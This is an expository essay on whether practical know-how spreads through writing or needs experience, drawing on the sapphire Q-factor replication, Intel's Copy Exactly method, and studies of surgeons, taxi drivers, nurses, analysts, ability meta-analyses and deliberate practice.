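Handwork played a larger part in a case that Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed at Glasgow University. Physicists planning gravitational wave detectors wanted to make the mirrors from a material that goes on vibrating for a long time. This property is measured by the quality factor, Q = πfτ, where f is the number of vibrations per second and τ is the time in seconds that a vibration takes to shrink to 37% of its starting size. A team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but for some twenty years no one elsewhere got above about 50 million. The samples vibrated roughly 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 400 million corresponds to a τ of about 53 minutes, and a Q of 50 million to under seven minutes.

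To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it and pumps out the air. An electric field sets the crystal vibrating, and a laser tracks the vibration as it fades. Energy also escapes into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, which lowers the measured Q, so the skill lies in keeping these losses small.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't get a high reading in either place. Over the following months, the Glasgow group tried twenty different suspensions on a crystal Checkhov had left, and their best reading was about 20 million. Checkhov then looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back with another crystal in 1999, and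 after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured more than 100 million. They got a similar result with American sapphire. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow group could have been written in a footnote. They had been pumping out air for two and a half hours before each run. He halved that time and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He hung the crystal on fine Chinese silk instead of steel piano wire, and he kept the thread very short, because the frequencies at which a short thread vibrates are further apart and so less likely to match the crystal's. The Moscow group's book showed a crystal on a short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic.

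The Glasgow physicists themselves thought they had mainly learned patience. They had been inclined to accept a value that came up several times in one morning, whereas Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed it. A paper could include this too, and Collins suggests that experimenters should report how many months and runs their first success took, and how many runs a new sample still takes.

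Greasing the thread is the best candidate for something that people have to learn by hand. The Moscow book mentions that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal, but Collins points out that there is no vocabulary for exact amounts of pork fat. The thread sticks and slips if there is too little grease, and the crystal wobbles if there is too much. After enough practice, one of the Glasgow physicists could look at the band of grease on a crystal and judge that it was slightly too thin. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method, found that only some people had the right kind of skin, and began recording in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread. The physicists learned the right amount by practice, but someone could perhaps have weighed the thread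 before and after greasing, or photographed good and bad bands, so the case doesn't show that practice was the only way to learn it.

It is also hard to say how much of the success came from the know-how Checkhov passed on. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were genuine, though they had not seen a high reading. This confidence kept them going through months of failure. By 1999 they also had a better crystal and another year of practice. Visits were not strictly necessary either, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had replicated the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

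### Copying a whole factory

In the early 1990s the chip maker Intel adopted a method that doesn't require anyone to know which details matter. The company develops each new manufacturing process on a research line and then sets it up in other factories. Engineers used to try to improve the process during the move, for example by buying newer machines or changing recipes. In one generation of chips, a reliability problem delayed the opening of a new factory by three months, and matching the research line's yield (the number of good chips per wafer) took about a year.

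Under the new method, called Copy Exactly, engineers reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They may make an exception only if copying is physically impossible or a change has an overwhelming benefit. For example, an engineer may not use a different pump with fewer bends in the vacuum line, even if they promise to keep the pressure the same, because the two arrangements might behave differently as they age or as conditions change. Intel was this cautious because the length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect, and even barometric pressure had turned out to matter.

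Engineers then compare the new line with the old one at four stages: the gases, temperatures and power that go into each machine, the result of each step, small test structures, and the finished chips. If they find a difference, they must trace its cause. They are not allowed to compensate by adjusting something else, because that could upset a property that nobody measures.

By Intel's own account, the first two factories to use the method matched the research line's yield from the start. When a subtle fault appeared in the chips' metal lines, engineers checked the known exceptions and looked for copying errors. They found two possible causes and within a week traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe. Copying shortens the search because it leaves fewer differences to check. If any combination of 20 differences could cause a fault, there are more than a million possible explanations,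 but with two differences there are only three. Other improvements may account for part of the gain, though, because Intel was comparing one generation of chips with another and no factory was running the same process the old way.

Intel's factories all work from the same written specifications, and Copy Exactly makes up for what these omit by duplicating the equipment, including details whose importance nobody has recognised. It probably does less for manual skill. Intel counted the workmanship of routine maintenance among the things that matter but are hard to measure, and engineers can't copy a colleague's skill the way they copy a pipe, so they rely on regular inspections of both lines. The method also requires a setting that people can duplicate, which a builder may not have, since he can't order a second board with the same curve.

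### Learning from video

In the study *Basic microsurgical skills can be taught to novices with video material only*, surgical novices who learned stitching under magnification from video alone improved as much as those with a hands-on tutor. The training lasted eight hours and the video 18 minutes. The study cites an earlier randomised trial of 77 medical students with a similar result, though that trial used more than three hours of video and four days of training. *Effectiveness of Digital Teaching Under Pandemic Conditions for the Donati Suture Technique* reports that students also learned a stitch used to close wounds from a video and retained the skill.

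These results count against the idea that manual skill passes only through personal contact. But the novices still had to practise, so the video replaced the tutor, not the experience. They were also learning basic stitches, which surgeons have taught for a long time, so whoever makes the video knows where beginners go wrong. In 1971 a film about the TEA laser might well have left out the capacitor lead, since even successful builders didn't know it mattered.

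### How typical are these cases?

The laser and sapphire studies establish that people can have the published instructions and still lack something they need, and they show how visits can supply it. They don't show how common this is. Collins warned that the laser was an unusually suitable example, because the field was new and its practitioners had not picked up the unwritten part during their training. In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he says he was lucky to get "a very clean result". A working TEA laser could make its target smoke, so he could easily tell who had succeeded. When he studied gravitational wave detectors, the physicists disagreed about what a working detector would detect.

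His sample may also have been biased towards laboratories with contacts, because he found them by asking each laboratory for the names of others. To look for isolated laboratories, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications, and searched for papers citing the original work. He found none. But these searches found only three, four and one, respectively, of the seven laboratories he already knew about. If the searches were independent, and an isolated laboratory was as easy to find as the others, the chance that all three would miss it is 4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7, or about one in five. He could therefore have missed a laboratory that built the laser from published papers alone.

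The larger problem is that sociologists have little reason to write about a technique that spreads through print. Suppose that 50 techniques in 1,000 fail to spread in writing, and that researchers write up one in ten of the failures and one in 190 of the successes. They will publish five case histories of each kind, and readers may conclude that writing fails half the time, when it fails only 5% of the time.

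A fairer test would choose techniques without regard to whether anyone had trouble copying them. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, came closer to this by trying to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers, but they completed only 50. A companion paper, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, lists obstacles including poor documentation of methods, authors' failure to share data and materials, and difficulties in the laboratory. Much of what was missing was ordinary. The data needed to calculate the size of the original effect were publicly available for only 4 of the 193 experiments. Since the original authors could have posted such data, the 74% of experiments that the team didn't complete is probably far above the share in which the know-how was hard to write down.

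## Work records: does experience carry over to a new place?

Hospitals, taxi regulators and factories keep records on everyone who does a job, including people who learned it easily and would never appear in a case history. Economists have used these records to follow individual workers through several places, or new workers through their first months, and to check whether experience gained in one place improves their work in another. If it does, they have learned something general about the trade. If it helps only where they gained it, they may have learned local details, or they may depend on colleagues and equipment they can't take with them.

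Following one person also keeps reasoning ability roughly constant, so it measures the gain from experience, P(r, e′) − P(r, e), more cleanly than comparing veterans with beginners does. These studies can also show how much of that gain depends on the place, which a count of years on the job can't. They don't estimate the gain from better reasoning, so they can't show on their own that a task is interaction-limited.

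### What a surgeon loses by changing hospitals

Most heart surgeons in Pennsylvania in the 1990s worked under contract with hospitals rather than on staff, and in an average quarter about 30% of them operated at two or more hospitals. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, used the state's records of more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. A surgeon who operates at two hospitals in the same few months has the same training and manual skill at both, so differences in results must have some other cause. The researchers tested whether a patient's risk of dying in hospital, adjusted for age and illness, was related to how many bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, at that hospital and elsewhere.

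Each extra operation at the same hospital was associated with a fall of 0.0111 in the log odds of death, compared with 0.0007 for each extra operation elsewhere. Suppose a patient's risk of dying is 1.8%, the model's figure for an average patient, and the surgeon did 20 more operations last quarter. If he did them at this hospital, the odds of death are multiplied by 0.80 and the risk falls to about 1.45%. If he did them elsewhere, the odds are multiplied by 0.99 and the risk falls to about 1.78%. That is about 3.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 such patients in the first case and about 0.25 fewer in the second. On these figures, about 93% of the reduction in risk does not carry over when the surgeon changes hospitals.

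That percentage is very uncertain. The standard error of the figure for operations elsewhere is 0.0049, seven times the figure. The difference between the two kinds of operation is statistically significant at the 3% level, so operations elsewhere are probably worth less, but they could still be worth nine tenths as much.

The 93% is also a share of the benefit from one busier quarter, so it is little evidence about a surgeon's skill as a whole. Heart surgeons train for up to seven years after medical school, and nothing in the study suggests that they lose this training when they operate at a second hospital. Patients of surgeons who split their time between hospitals had a risk-adjusted death rate of 3.35%, compared with 3.01% for patients of other surgeons, and the difference was not significant. Huckman and Pisano estimate that if surgeons who split their time had treated all their patients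 at their main hospital, about 12 of 598 deaths a year in Pennsylvania would have been prevented.

Some surgeons may do worse at their second hospital because the hospital itself is worse. The researchers allowed for this by including each hospital's recent death rate in one version of their model and giving each hospital its own baseline in another. The result hardly changed. Surgeons who bring a hospital much of its business may also get the best nurses and anaesthetists. When the researchers added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypasses to the model, the benefit of operations at the same hospital shrank by about a fifth. It also became harder to distinguish from the benefit of operations elsewhere, with the difference significant only at the 13% level. Better staff may therefore explain part of the result.

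Selection is harder to rule out. A surgeon who got on well with one hospital's staff from the first day may attract more patients there because of good results, rather than get good results because of the high volume. The researchers used the previous quarter's operations to reduce this problem, but a partnership that works well in one quarter usually still works well in the next. They accept that their data cannot separate learning from initial compatibility. They think familiarity with the hospital is part of the explanation, but leave open whether this means familiarity with particular people, the way teams are organised or routines.

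### Learning the streets

Taxi drivers work alone, in nearly identical cars, and charge the same rates, so teammates and equipment can't explain much of what they gain from experience. In *Learning by Driving*, Haggag, McManus and Paci (2017) obtained records of all 171 million yellow-taxi rides in New York City in 2009. They compared 1,771 new drivers with 4,522 experienced ones, mainly by the fares they earned in the hour after the third drop-off of a shift.

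The average new driver earned 7% more in that hour by his hundredth shift than on his first, and most of the improvement came within about 40 shifts. The estimated gain would have been 23% if the researchers had not adjusted for the time and place of each shift. Taxi fleets assign shifts partly by seniority, so new drivers tend to get the worse ones, and a simple comparison would wrongly credit the gain from better shifts to better driving. The researchers compared each driver with himself, so the 7% does not come from weak drivers giving up. The *Online Appendix to Learning by Driving* reports slightly faster learning when the researchers count only drivers who worked in every month after they started.

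To separate local from general experience, the researchers used the fact that passengers choose where a ride ends. A driver therefore has to start looking for his next fare in a place he didn't pick, which he may know well or hardly at all. The researchers checked that drop-off locations were close to random, and found that at any given hour, passengers took new and experienced drivers to equally lucrative neighbourhoods. They divided the city into 220 neighbourhoods and counted each new driver's earlier drop-offs in each one.

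By the study's estimates, a driver with 100 earlier drop-offs in a neighbourhood waits about 7% less for the next passenger there than a driver with none, roughly a minute off an average wait of 14 minutes. Drop-offs elsewhere in the city had no significant effect on the wait, even in adjoining neighbourhoods. This is the clearest evidence in these records that workers learn local details by being in a place.

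Experience elsewhere did raise drivers' earnings over the full hour. Some of this may be general skill, since by their hundredth shift drivers also covered trips of similar length about 5% faster. But an hour usually includes further drop-offs in other neighbourhoods, so what looks like general experience may be local knowledge of those neighbourhoods. It isn't possible to tell from the study how much of the 7% gain in earnings came from each.

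Experience mattered most where passengers were scarce. After a drop-off in the worst quarter of places and times, a driver on his first shift earned 14% less than an experienced driver would have. In the best quarter he earned only 2% less, presumably because anyone can find a passenger on a crowded corner. New drivers needed about 67 shifts to close the gap in the hardest situations. Haggag and colleagues mention that established drivers might gradually tell newcomers about good spots. They think this matters less than what drivers see for themselves, but the ride data don't show what drivers tell each other.

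### People, teams and organisations

Outside the taxi trade, workers who move usually leave colleagues behind as well as a place, so it matters who or what holds the knowledge. *Personal* knowledge belongs to one worker and may be general or local. *Team* knowledge lies in how particular people work together, as when a nurse hands a surgeon an instrument before being asked. *Organisational* knowledge is in procedures, records and equipment, such as the recipes and pipework that Intel copied from one factory to the next. Researchers can tell the three apart by looking at what happens when people move.

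| Knowledge | One worker moves | The whole team moves | New staff replace the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, general | The worker still uses it | The team still uses it | The old staff take it away |
| Personal, local | Mostly useless in the new place | Mostly useless in the new place | The old place loses it |
| Team | Lost | The team still uses it | The old place loses it |
| Organisational | Stays behind | Stays behind | New staff can use it |

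Nurses join and leave hospital units all the time, which makes them a good group to study. In *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment* (2014), Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues studied 907,993 patients in 151 units of the US veterans' hospital system. They calculated how much longer or shorter each patient stayed than expected for their illness. Then they compared each unit with itself from month to month, as nurses went on leave, resigned or arrived.

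Bartel and colleagues found that when nurses' average time on the unit was a year longer, patients' stays were 1.33% shorter, or about an hour and a half on a five-day stay. Time the nurses had spent elsewhere in the same hospital made no significant difference, and neither did their total years in nursing. An extra hour of care per patient per day from a regular registered nurse shortened the stay by about 3.4%, but an extra hour from a temporary agency nurse had no detectable effect. The paper cites earlier research that found no significant difference between agency and staff nurses in education or previous experience, so the agency nurses probably lacked something specific to the unit.

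Selection seems a minor problem here. Nurses were no more likely to leave or transfer after a month in which patients stayed unusually long, and managers rarely moved nurses between units of the same type. Length of stay is an imperfect measure, though, because a patient can go home early without being any healthier.

Agency nurses know neither the ward's equipment nor its staff, so studying them can't separate the effect of knowing the place from the effect of knowing the team. The researchers therefore looked separately at months when an experienced nurse had just left or a new one had just joined. Productivity fell by more than the change in the nurses' own experience would predict, which suggests that the remaining nurses had lost some of the knowledge they held as a team.

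Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, tested the team explanation more directly, using American Medicare claims for two heart procedures. She measured how much the doctor performing the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient during the hospital stay. An increase of one standard deviation in shared experience was associated with 10–14% fewer deaths within 30 days. If the same holds for bypass surgery, Huckman and Pisano's surgeons probably did worse at their second hospital partly because they had worked less with the people there.

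The nursing results may be less reliable. Kelly, Propper and Zaranko, in *Team Composition and the Returns to Human Capital*, also studied hospital nursing teams, using deaths as the outcome. Patients did worse when there was a shortage of nurses with more general skill or more experience of the organisation, but the study found "no clear returns to location- or team-specific experience". Bartel and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with time on the unit mattering and time elsewhere in the hospital not. Perhaps knowing a ward helps nurses get patients home faster but does little to prevent deaths. Kelly and colleagues found the greatest harm among patients with sepsis, which nurses have to spot early, and nurses may be able to take that ability from one ward to another. It is unclear how much of the benefit of a nurse's experience is specific to the ward.

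Star analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, provide a useful test because some changed employers alone and others moved with colleagues. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that stars who changed employers did worse immediately and for at least five years. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda (2004) used data on analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The decline was worst for analysts who moved alone or went to a firm with weaker capabilities. Those who moved between equally capable firms also did worse, but only for two years. Analysts who brought teammates or moved to a stronger firm showed no significant decline.

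If stars had mainly lost local knowledge of their old firm, bringing teammates should not have helped much, since the teammates would also have been new to the firm they joined. The pattern fits team knowledge and organisational support better, although a stronger firm's resources could hide a loss of local knowledge. But stars are analysts with exceptional recent results, so some would have declined even without moving. Firms may also hire whole teams only around the analysts they are most confident in. Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, calls the portability of talent a myth, which goes further than the study, where two groups of movers showed no significant decline.

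MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* suggests that hair stylists, massage therapists and chefs may be different because they can take their expertise and their devoted customers with them, but it does not measure this. The customers may matter most, since much of what a stylist learns on the job is about particular people's hair. If her clients follow her across town, she can still use that local knowledge, whereas a taxi driver who moves can no longer use what he knows about his old neighbourhood.

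In a factory, knowledge may remain after everyone who produced it has left. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) tracked learning at hundreds of processes in a major car maker's assembly plant. Workers were an important channel for the learning, but they did not retain most of the knowledge themselves. The researchers consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker might report that a door panel keeps catching, and an engineer might alter the fixture, so that the next person to do the job never learns there was a problem. Haggag and colleagues note that learning at the plant took place over about the same length of time as it did among the taxi drivers they studied, but led to far more improvement.

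The car plant is a good example of version (b) of the claim, that somebody must have acted but others can then use the result. The plant needed experience to improve, but a new worker with none could still benefit from the altered fixture. Measuring each worker's time at the plant would have missed most of this.

Organisations can also forget. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that a manufacturer's past experience lost value over time and only partly carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. Costs did not simply fall as the manufacturer built more planes, contrary to the usual learning curve. Organisations, like surgeons, evidently have to keep using what they have learned in order to retain it.

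### A forecast in place of experience

If a driver's local knowledge is mostly knowing where passengers are likely to be, other drivers' records should contain much of it. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied a program that a technology company had trained on recent taxi journeys in Yokohama, Japan. The program predicts demand and suggests a route on which the driver is likely to find a passenger. The company let about 500 drivers use it free in December 2019, and the researchers analysed 62,309 searches for a passenger by 520 drivers.

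Searches took longer with the program on than off, averaging 15.6 minutes compared with 11.7, because drivers turned it on when passengers were scarce. The researchers therefore compared each driver's own searches with the program on and off, allowing for the district, date and hour, and found that it shortened them by 5.1%. They also ranked drivers by how quickly they had found passengers in the previous two months. The program shortened searches by 7.4% for the weakest third of drivers and 6.1% for the middle third, but by almost nothing for the best third.

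For the weakest third, the saving is about the same as a new driver in New York gained from 100 drop-offs in a neighbourhood. The cities and methods differ too much to draw a close comparison, but the match shows that a forecast can help as much as a noticeable amount of local practice. Drivers also tended to turn the program on sooner in districts where they seldom worked, so they seem to have used it to make up for missing local knowledge. The data still came from people driving those streets, so this is another case of version (b).

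The best drivers may have gained nothing because they already knew the information the program provided. Strong and weak drivers followed its suggestions about equally often, on 64% and 62% of the route, so the best drivers were not simply ignoring it. However, the estimate for the best third is imprecise, and drivers had the program on in only 5% of all searches. Kanazawa and colleagues also had no information on how long anyone had been driving. Some of the weakest third may have been veterans who had never become good at finding passengers, so the study shows that data can stand in for skill but only suggests that it can stand in for experience. The benefit might also shrink if every driver in the city used the program, because they would compete for the same passengers.

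Most of the difference between drivers remained. Without the program, the weakest third took about 67% longer than the best third to find a passenger, and with it they would still have taken about 55% longer. Part of the remaining difference came from habits that a beginner could learn from a sentence and use in any city. The researchers mention that good drivers stop at the front of the queue at a red light, where people on the pavement can see them, and avoid driving just behind another empty taxi.

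## Meta-analyses: ability, job knowledge and practice

Hospital and taxi records show what workers gain from experience, but not what they would gain by reasoning better. Psychologists who advise employers on hiring have measured both, in hundreds of jobs. They test workers' *general mental ability*, which is what scores on verbal, numerical and reasoning tests have in common, and compare the results with the same workers' job performance. A meta-analysis pools many such studies. General mental ability is the closest measure of abstract reasoning in this research, but a rough one, because a vocabulary test also measures how much somebody has read.

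The results are mostly correlations. If ability and performance correlate at 0.3, a worker who is one standard deviation above average in ability will typically be 0.3 standard deviations above average in performance.

### From ability to performance

In *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge* (1986), Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge combined four studies covering 1,474 workers. They used path analysis, in which researchers draw arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects and estimate the strength of each arrow from the correlations between the variables. The strength of an indirect route is the product of the strengths of its arrows. Suppose that raising ability by one standard deviation raises job knowledge by 0.5 standard deviations, and that raising job knowledge by one standard deviation raises performance by 0.6. Raising ability by one standard deviation then raises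 performance by 0.3 standard deviations through job knowledge, on top of any direct effect.

The researchers measured performance with work samples, which are tests where people do some of the job's tasks. Job knowledge had the strongest effect on scores. Experience and ability each had a large effect on job knowledge and a smaller direct effect on scores, and their effects were similar in size. By the comparison of gains proposed at the start, experience and ability therefore matter about equally, at least in jobs of medium complexity where workers average two or three years of experience and differ widely in how much they have. In a group with equal experience, ability would look more important because experience could not explain any of the differences in performance.

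If ability works mainly through job knowledge, then good reasoners do better mainly because they have learned more in the same time. Their advantage should shrink once everyone has had time to learn the job. Suppose one worker learns half of what she doesn't yet know each year, and another learns a quarter. After two years they know 75% and 44% of the job, but after ten they know nearly 100% and 94%. The gap is widest after about two years, which is roughly when Schmidt and colleagues measured it.

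Yet *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reports that ability still predicts performance after long experience. This could be because reasoning helps directly, or because the job keeps changing. If a fifth of what the two workers know goes out of date at the end of every year, they level off at about 67% and 50%, so the slower learner never catches up.

Ree, Carretta and Teachout (1995), in *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*, followed 3,428 officers who completed a 53-week course. The trainees took 11 written tests and flew six check flights, graded by examiners who had never flown with them before. Ability affected flying only indirectly, by helping trainees learn the classroom material, and those who learned more of it flew better. Performance on the early check flights also strongly influenced performance on the later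 ones. Classroom knowledge therefore seems to have helped, but not to have replaced the skill that trainees gained in the cockpit or brought to it.

Ree and colleagues suggest that ability may have shown no direct effect because all the trainees had little flying experience. The sample also excludes trainees who dropped out, typically about 22%. In a laboratory study, *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship*, 200 undergraduates ran a simulated truck dispatching office. Their job knowledge predicted performance better than their ability did, and again accounted for the effect of ability.

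Path analysis cannot show that its assumed causal directions are correct. People who pick up a job easily may stay in it longer, so knowledge could lead to experience as well as the reverse. Ree and colleagues quote a definition of job knowledge as the facts, principles and concepts that are important in a job, and a worker can learn many of those from a manual. The pilots learned theirs in a classroom. A strong effect of job knowledge is therefore compatible with version (b) of the claim, that a record of other people's experience can be enough. Tests that an employer can give to everyone in an occupation probably also leave out most local detail.

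### How large the effects are

For years the standard estimates of how well various tests predict job performance came from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, revised most of them downwards:

| What the employer measures | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
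| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that the more able of two randomly chosen workers will perform better about 67% of the time. At a correlation of 0.31, this falls to 60%.

The dispute is mainly about *range restriction*. Researchers can usually measure performance only among people who were hired, and if an employer hires only high scorers, their scores will be close together. This makes the correlation lower than it would be among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. In the studies behind the figure of 0.51, the raw correlation between ability and performance was 0.28. Allowing for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it by a further 42%.

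Sackett and colleagues argue that the last step was a mistake. Those employers had all hired their workers without using the ability test, and most of the workers took it later, as employees. When an employer picks the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores falls by 40%. If the employer instead picks them by a method that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the spread falls by less than 10%. The old correction would make sense only if the employers' methods had correlated with ability at 0.8 or more, and the highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find was about 0.5. Dropping the correction accounts for about three quarters of the fall from 0.51 to 0.31. The rest comes from using more studies and jobs of every level of complexity.

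Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the advice not to correct for range restriction in studies of existing employees. Other critics object to pooling simple and complex jobs. In case their assumptions were moderately wrong, Sackett and colleagues had also calculated results with a modest correction for range restriction and a lower assumed reliability for supervisors' ratings. These changes raise the figure for ability to 0.36 and the one for job knowledge to 0.47. Sackett and colleagues' case against the full correction looks strong, and job knowledge stays ahead of ability under both sets of assumptions.

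The revision also changes the estimated direct effect of ability on performance. In the 1998 review, the correlation between ability and job knowledge was 0.48. With the new figures, the direct effect of ability is (0.31 − 0.48 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.48²), or about 0.15, and the indirect effect through job knowledge is about 0.16. With the old figures, the direct effect is 0.36 and the indirect effect 0.15. So whether reasoning helps mainly by speeding up learning depends partly on who is right about range restriction. This calculation is rough because the correlations come from different sets of workers.

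This evidence also relies mostly on supervisors' opinions. Schmidt and colleagues found that a worker's job knowledge affected the supervisor's rating several times more strongly than performance on the work sample did. People who can explain the job well may impress supervisors, in which case these studies understate the importance of skills that are hard to put into words.

### Experience before hiring

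The figure in the last row of the table, 0.07, is lower for a different reason. It comes from Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, which covers only experience people had before a new employer hired them. The performance estimate rests on 32 studies of 8,463 workers. At 0.07, the more experienced of two new recruits will perform better about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers advise employers not to select people by the usual measures of experience unless better evidence appears. In Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance*, Van Iddekinge reports finding "almost no relationship in most cases".

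A correlation near zero could mean that experience teaches people little, or that it teaches them a great deal about their old workplace, most of which is useless in the new one. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how much the same kind of worker gains from experience in the new job. The evidence favours the second explanation, since Schmidt and colleagues found a substantial gain from experience on the job, and surgeons and taxi drivers seem to gain mostly from experience in the same place.

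However, an older meta-analysis, as quoted in Econlib's *Work Experience and Job Performance* (2013), found that experience of a particular task predicted performance best and experience at the level of the organisation predicted it worst. If the valuable knowledge were about the employer as a whole, time with the employer should have predicted performance better. Local knowledge may concern something much smaller, such as the individual neighbourhoods the taxi drivers learned. But task experience can also be general, since a welder who has made a thousand overhead welds can probably make them in another shipyard. Van Iddekinge and colleagues likewise found that experience of specific tasks predicted how well recruits did in training, although few studies had measured such experience.

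The figure of 0.07 may also have more ordinary explanations. Counting years is a poor way to measure experience. In the meta-analysis that Econlib quotes, the amount of experience (such as how many times someone has done a task) predicted performance better than time did. If a job takes a year to learn and every recruit has done it for at least three, the extra years will predict nothing, even though the first year was essential. Employers also tend to hire inexperienced people only if they are impressive in some other way, so the inexperienced people they hire may be unusually able, which would hide some of the benefit of experience. Supervisors may also judge newcomers leniently. This would fit the older meta-analysis, which found a stronger relationship between experience and performance when researchers used hard measures such as work samples.

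### Deliberate practice

People spend much of their time on the job without trying to improve. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues argued that what matters is *deliberate practice*, structured activities designed to improve performance, such as a violinist's daily work on difficult passages. In *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) tested this on 157 results from more than 11,000 people. They calculated the share of the variance in performance (a measure of how much people differ) that differences in practice could account for.

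| Field | Share of variance | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | under 1% | under 0.10 |

The 26% figure isn't small by the standards of this research, although these results are often taken to show that practice matters less than people think. A correlation of 0.31 between ability and job performance explains just under 10% of the variance. Practice therefore predicts skill at games better than ability predicts performance at work, though the two figures come from different activities and shouldn't be compared too closely. Most of the differences between players remain unexplained. Gobet and Campitelli found in 2007 that some chess players had reached master level after little more than 3,000 hours of practice, while others had put in over 23,000.

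Ericsson's main objection was that many of the studies had not measured deliberate practice as he defined it. Some counted activities that no teacher had designed for the learner, or that gave little feedback. Including such activities would weaken the correlation if they teach less. In reply, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, argue that Ericsson and his colleagues had defined deliberate practice inconsistently over the years, which makes the theory hard to test. Both points seem fair. The theory would be true but uninformative if the definition were strict enough to exclude most unsuccessful practice.

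Measurement error also matters, because people have to remember how much they practised years ago. Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, accepts that this error accounts for some of the unexplained variance, and cites an earlier reanalysis in which practice explained about a third of the reliable variance in chess and music. For the professions, better measurement would have to raise the share explained by practice enormously to bring it near the share for games.

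None of these studies assigned people to practise more or less. A child who wins at chess is likely to play more, so some of the correlation may arise because skill leads to practice. The 26% figure describes variation between players, not the share of a player's skill that comes from practice. If every player in a group had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the variation in their skill, even though none of them could play without it.

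### When experience teaches little

Practice helps only if people can learn from the results what to change. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an experienced person's intuition. They had expected to disagree, as Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying skilled fire commanders. The first condition is that the environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what is happening or will happen next. The second is that people must have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

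Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but could not at first explain how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about specific cases. Some of the cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so reasoning from general medical knowledge would have misled a nurse. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and used them to train newcomers. Somebody had to learn these signs at the bedside, but they could then be written down, which again fits version (b).

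Share prices fail the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Long-term political forecasting fails it too. In a large study by Philip Tetlock, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Other settings give misleading feedback. An early twentieth-century physician believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and confirmed his own predictions. More patients would only have made him more confident. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is generally a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same.

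Tasks like these form a third class, in which feedback limits performance. If 45 in 100 yes-or-no answers are wrong, each answer supplies at most about 0.007 bits of information. Finding the right one of 1,024 settings then takes at least about 1,400 trials on average, compared with 10 when every answer is correct. Somebody who gets one answer a week would need about 27 years. Neither a more experienced worker nor a better reasoner will do well, so the useful remedy is faster or more accurate feedback, where possible.

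Statistical formulas can help when cues are weak but real. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared formulas with the judgement of clinicians and similar experts. The formulas did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. A formula built on thousands of cases can detect a weak pattern that no individual would notice, and it gives the same answer every time. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. The clinicians had learned something useful but applied it inconsistently, and neither more experience nor better reasoning would necessarily have fixed that.

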